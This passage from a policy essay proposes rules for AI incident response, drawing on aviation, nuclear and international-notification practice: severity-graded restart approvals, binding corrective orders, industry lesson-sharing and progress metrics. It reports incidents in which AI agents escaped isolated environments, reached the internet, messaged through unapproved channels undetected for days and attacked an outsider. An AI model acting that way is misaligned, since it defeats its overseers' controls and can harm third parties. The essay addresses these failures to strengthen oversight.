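Authorities from Canada, Brazil and the EU helped evaluate the training, and each decided separately when to readmit the aircraft.

The FAA had a numerical estimate of the risk but still made the wrong decision, because the estimate depended on an assumption about pilots that nobody had tested well enough. An AI regulator will not have a credible estimate. It should base its decision to allow a restart on a demonstration that the controls work, including temporary ones such as a new line in the prompt or a person watching a screen.

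OpenAI's record follows a similar sequence of incident, correction, restart and another incident, although the harm was far smaller. The public accounts do not establish whether the work in August should have caught the configuration error in September.

### A rule for restarting

The strictness of the check can follow the severity grade.

| Grade | What the operator must show | Who agrees to the restart |
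|---|---|---|
| 1 | A written cause and correction | The operator |
| 2 | All the steps of the federal practice, including replays | A named senior executive; the regulator may object within five working days |
| 3 | The same, plus a fresh attack by an outside team that the regulator chooses | The regulator, within 15 working days of receiving a complete file |
| 4 | The same, plus confirmation from the emergency authorities that the threat has ended | The regulator, with no time limit |

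The Hugging Face incident was grade 3, so OpenAI would have needed the regulator's agreement to restart. Developers will object that a wait of several weeks lets competitors get ahead and delays useful safety research. The rule can limit these problems by covering only runs that use the control that failed, and by letting an operator resume earlier if the run has no network access or risky tools. A regulator that misses its own deadline should have to explain why in writing, because otherwise a staff shortage would in effect ban restarts.

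### Making corrections binding

One way aviation turns lessons into action is through airworthiness directives, which the FAA issues when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design. Under 14 CFR Part 39, a directive is a legally enforceable rule that lists the required inspections, limits and repairs. An operator breaks the law each time it uses an aircraft that doesn't comply. It can propose another way to comply if that provides an acceptable level of safety.

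The second is the duty to answer recommendations. The NTSB cannot order anyone to follow its safety recommendations, but under 49 U.S.C. § 1135 the Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days. The reply must accept the recommendation in full, accept it in part or refuse it, with a timetable for whatever is accepted and reasons for whatever is refused. Annex 13 sets the same 90-day deadline for recommendations between countries. The regulator keeps its discretion but cannot ignore a recommendation, and anyone can compare a refusal with what happened afterward. An AI regulator should have the same duty to answer an investigation board.

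AI law has weaker tools. GovAI recommends requiring developers to plan how they will fix failures, with follow-up to make sure they do. In the EU, a developer can offer commitments during its dialogue with the AI Office, and Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission make them binding. In California, a correction becomes enforceable if the developer writes it into its published safety framework. But the developer chooses what to write, and can later change the framework if it publishes its reasons.

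A directive for AI cannot copy aviation exactly. Every 737 MAX has the same approved design, whereas developers change their models constantly and need no licence to train them. The order should therefore apply to the failed control and to everything that relies on it. An order to OpenAI in September, after METR and Redwood had published their findings, might have read:

> 1. The unsafe condition is that agents can reach the internet from environments meant to isolate them and exchange messages through unapproved channels, and can do both for days before monitoring raises an alert.
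> 2. The order covers every training, test and internal run that uses the same isolation or monitoring software, whichever model is involved.
> 3. From today, no such run may have a network connection outside its environment.
> 4. Within 30 days, the developer must block unapproved channels between agents, identify tasks that cannot be solved by the intended method, and either remove those tasks or tell the agents they may give up.
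> 5. The correction is complete when an outside team appointed by the regulator has repeated the original escape and attempted new ones, and monitoring has raised an alert within one hour each time.
> 6. The developer may propose another measure that gives equal protection. It may appeal, but the order stays in force unless a court suspends it.
> 7. Any other developer or evaluator using the same test or isolation software must report within 14 days whether it has the same problem.

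The order specifies results and a test but leaves most of the engineering to the developer, which knows its systems better than the regulator does. Paragraph 7 corresponds to aviation's rule about other products of the same design. AI developers use different designs but may share tests, evaluators and open-source software.

### A warning that did not travel

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and cooling water escaped. The operators saw a rising water level on one instrument, concluded that the system had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. They noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes and isolated it. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power and suffered no damage.

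Engineers at the plant's designer, Babcock & Wilcox, realised that the same mistake at full power could uncover the reactor core. They wrote memos proposing clearer instructions for all the company's customers, but the proposal stalled internally. On 28 March 1979, 18 months after Davis-Besse, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, which had the same type of reactor. Operators there also cut back the emergency water. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

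US nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. INPO collects event reports from its members, picks out the important ones and sends recommendations to every plant. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, visit each plant about every two years and check whether it has acted on the recommendations. INPO grades the plants and shows the results to the companies' chief executives, and the industry's insurer takes its evaluations into account.

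Sharing a lesson does not guarantee that anyone applies it. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin liner. The industry had known about this kind of corrosion since the 1980s.

INPO's incentives also apply only partly to AI developers. In 1979 most US electricity companies had regional monopolies, so one company lost no customers by helping another, whereas AI developers compete directly. But they share the concern that kept INPO's members cooperating, which is that an accident at one company could bring restrictions on all of them.

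### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The nearest equivalent for AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and which Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information with one another. Workshop slides published by NIST list three subjects:

- vulnerabilities and weaknesses, such as ways to get past a model's safeguards;
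- threats, meaning attempts to steal or manipulate a model;
- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons or advanced hacking.

A report that a developer's own agents attacked an outsider does not clearly fit any of the three categories. Members could report the agents' hacking ability as a capability, but that would leave out why the agents used it and which controls failed. The slides describe no inspections to check whether members act on what they learn, and they state that the Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting. An evaluator such as AISI or an affected party such as Hugging Face has no automatic right to the information members share.

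The federal guidance encourages operators to share lessons more widely, with model developers, evaluators and infrastructure providers. But NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists incident information sharing and clearer responsibilities as future work.

One lesson did spread between developers in 2026, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its old transcripts. But a less conspicuous incident might never have led to a search. A regulator could make such searches routine by sending a short warning to every developer and evaluator and requiring each to reply within 14 days with what it checked and found. An institute like INPO could then visit them to verify their answers. The industry could pay for the institute, but the regulator should receive its findings, since developers have less reason than the nuclear companies had to be strict with one another.

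### Notification between countries

The Soviet Union did not announce the Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986 until two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Within five months governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It applies when a radioactive release has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another country. The country where the accident happened must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency and the countries that may be affected. It must give the time, location and nature of the accident, then send further information as it becomes available. Each country names a contact point that is available at all hours.

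The Convention has no penalties, and each government decides whether a release is significant enough to report. Its contact points and its acceptance of limited detail in early reports are still worth copying. An AI version could require notice when an agent may be active in another country's systems. In the Medicare case, the US government would then have had to warn Australia. But international notification depends on domestic reporting, because a government can pass on only what it knows, and OpenAI had no clear legal duty to tell the US government.

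The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published a common reporting framework in 2025. It has 29 criteria for describing an AI incident, a few of them mandatory, so that countries with different laws can record comparable facts. The OECD calls an event an incident if it led to harm and a hazard if it plausibly could have. The framework is voluntary and more useful for comparing cases than for handling an emergency. Eurasia Review suggests a record better suited to AI agents. It would include the original assignment, the tools available, the evidence for each conclusion and the conditions under which work resumed.

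China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes Washington's statement as referring to "SI incidents" and Beijing's to "AI incidents", and neither statement defines the term. In November, before travelling to China, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as a goal of the talks, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The next dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' Chinese-language report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

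When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. None of these accounts names a contact point, a deadline or a type of incident that either side must report, so the channel remains an unproven political commitment.

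Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing body with regular meetings and a narrow scope, drawing on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea. Political disputes can halt such bodies, as when China cancelled the maritime talks in 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. An incident channel would be more durable if technical staff ran it and tested it every month, whatever the state of relations.

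Few countries have systems that could feed into such a channel. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compared 24 countries using public information up to 31 August. Fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The organisation is based in Beijing and the writing group came mostly from Chinese institutions, but the finding is consistent with the gaps in US and European law. The comparison predates the US guidance of October and Australia's plans of November.

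### Obstacles to sharing

Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle to sharing lessons than companies tend to suggest. Other developers need to know which control failed, under what conditions, and what fixed it, but they rarely need the model's training data or design. The regulator can keep the full report and circulate a short version. A company that wants something removed from the short version should have to identify the secret and explain how publishing it would help a competitor.

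Antitrust law usually allows competing developers to exchange safety lessons, but discussing release dates or agreeing to stay paused together can look like a plan to restrict supply. A 2015 US law protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but it does not clearly cover an account of why an agent misbehaved. It also lapsed in autumn 2025 and Congress revived it only temporarily, so companies have to check whether it is in force. Developers avoid most of the antitrust problem if they report to a regulator that distributes the lessons, because they then have nothing to negotiate with one another.

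Publishing some details would help attackers. The usual answer is to tell the people who can fix a flaw before telling the public, as OpenAI did with a flaw it found in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times reports that the underlying fault had been corrected in Brotli's source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but that no new version was released at the time. Users kept running the faulty version for months. Secrecy should therefore end on a fixed date, or once the fix has reached the people who need it.

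National figures are hard to compare because definitions differ. AISI's tests count as an incident under the model clause and a control incident under the federal guidance. Under the OECD's terms they are probably only a hazard, because they did no real-world harm. Countries don't have to agree on the labels if they record the same facts, such as the limit crossed, the systems reached and the harm done. Each country can then sort the records by its own definitions.

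### Measuring whether lessons are applied

A regulator can track a few figures from year to year.

| Measure | Position in 2026 | Sign of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Days from event to detection | 11 at Hugging Face, about 53 for Medicare, 72 for the Philadelphia tip | Seven or fewer |
| Who noticed first | The operator in three of the five cases where this is known | The operator in nearly all cases |
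| Repeated failures | OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised internet access in July and September | No repeat within 12 months of a correction |
| Corrections verified by an outsider | METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's patches by late October | All corrections at grades 3 and 4 |
| Other developers' replies to a warning | No system exists | All within 14 days |
| Result of a surprise test | No system exists | Every developer's controls stop a past escape and a new variation of it |

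The number of reported incidents should not be on this list, because it also rises when people report more honestly or developers run more agents. If the regulator collected the number of runs, it could correct for developers running more agents, but not for more honest reporting.

The surprise test is the hardest measure to manipulate. The regulator's own team repeats last year's escape in a safe copy of the developer's environment, so the developer cannot easily fake the result. By contrast, a developer can answer a warning with a form letter, or mark a correction as finished when it has only changed a written policy.
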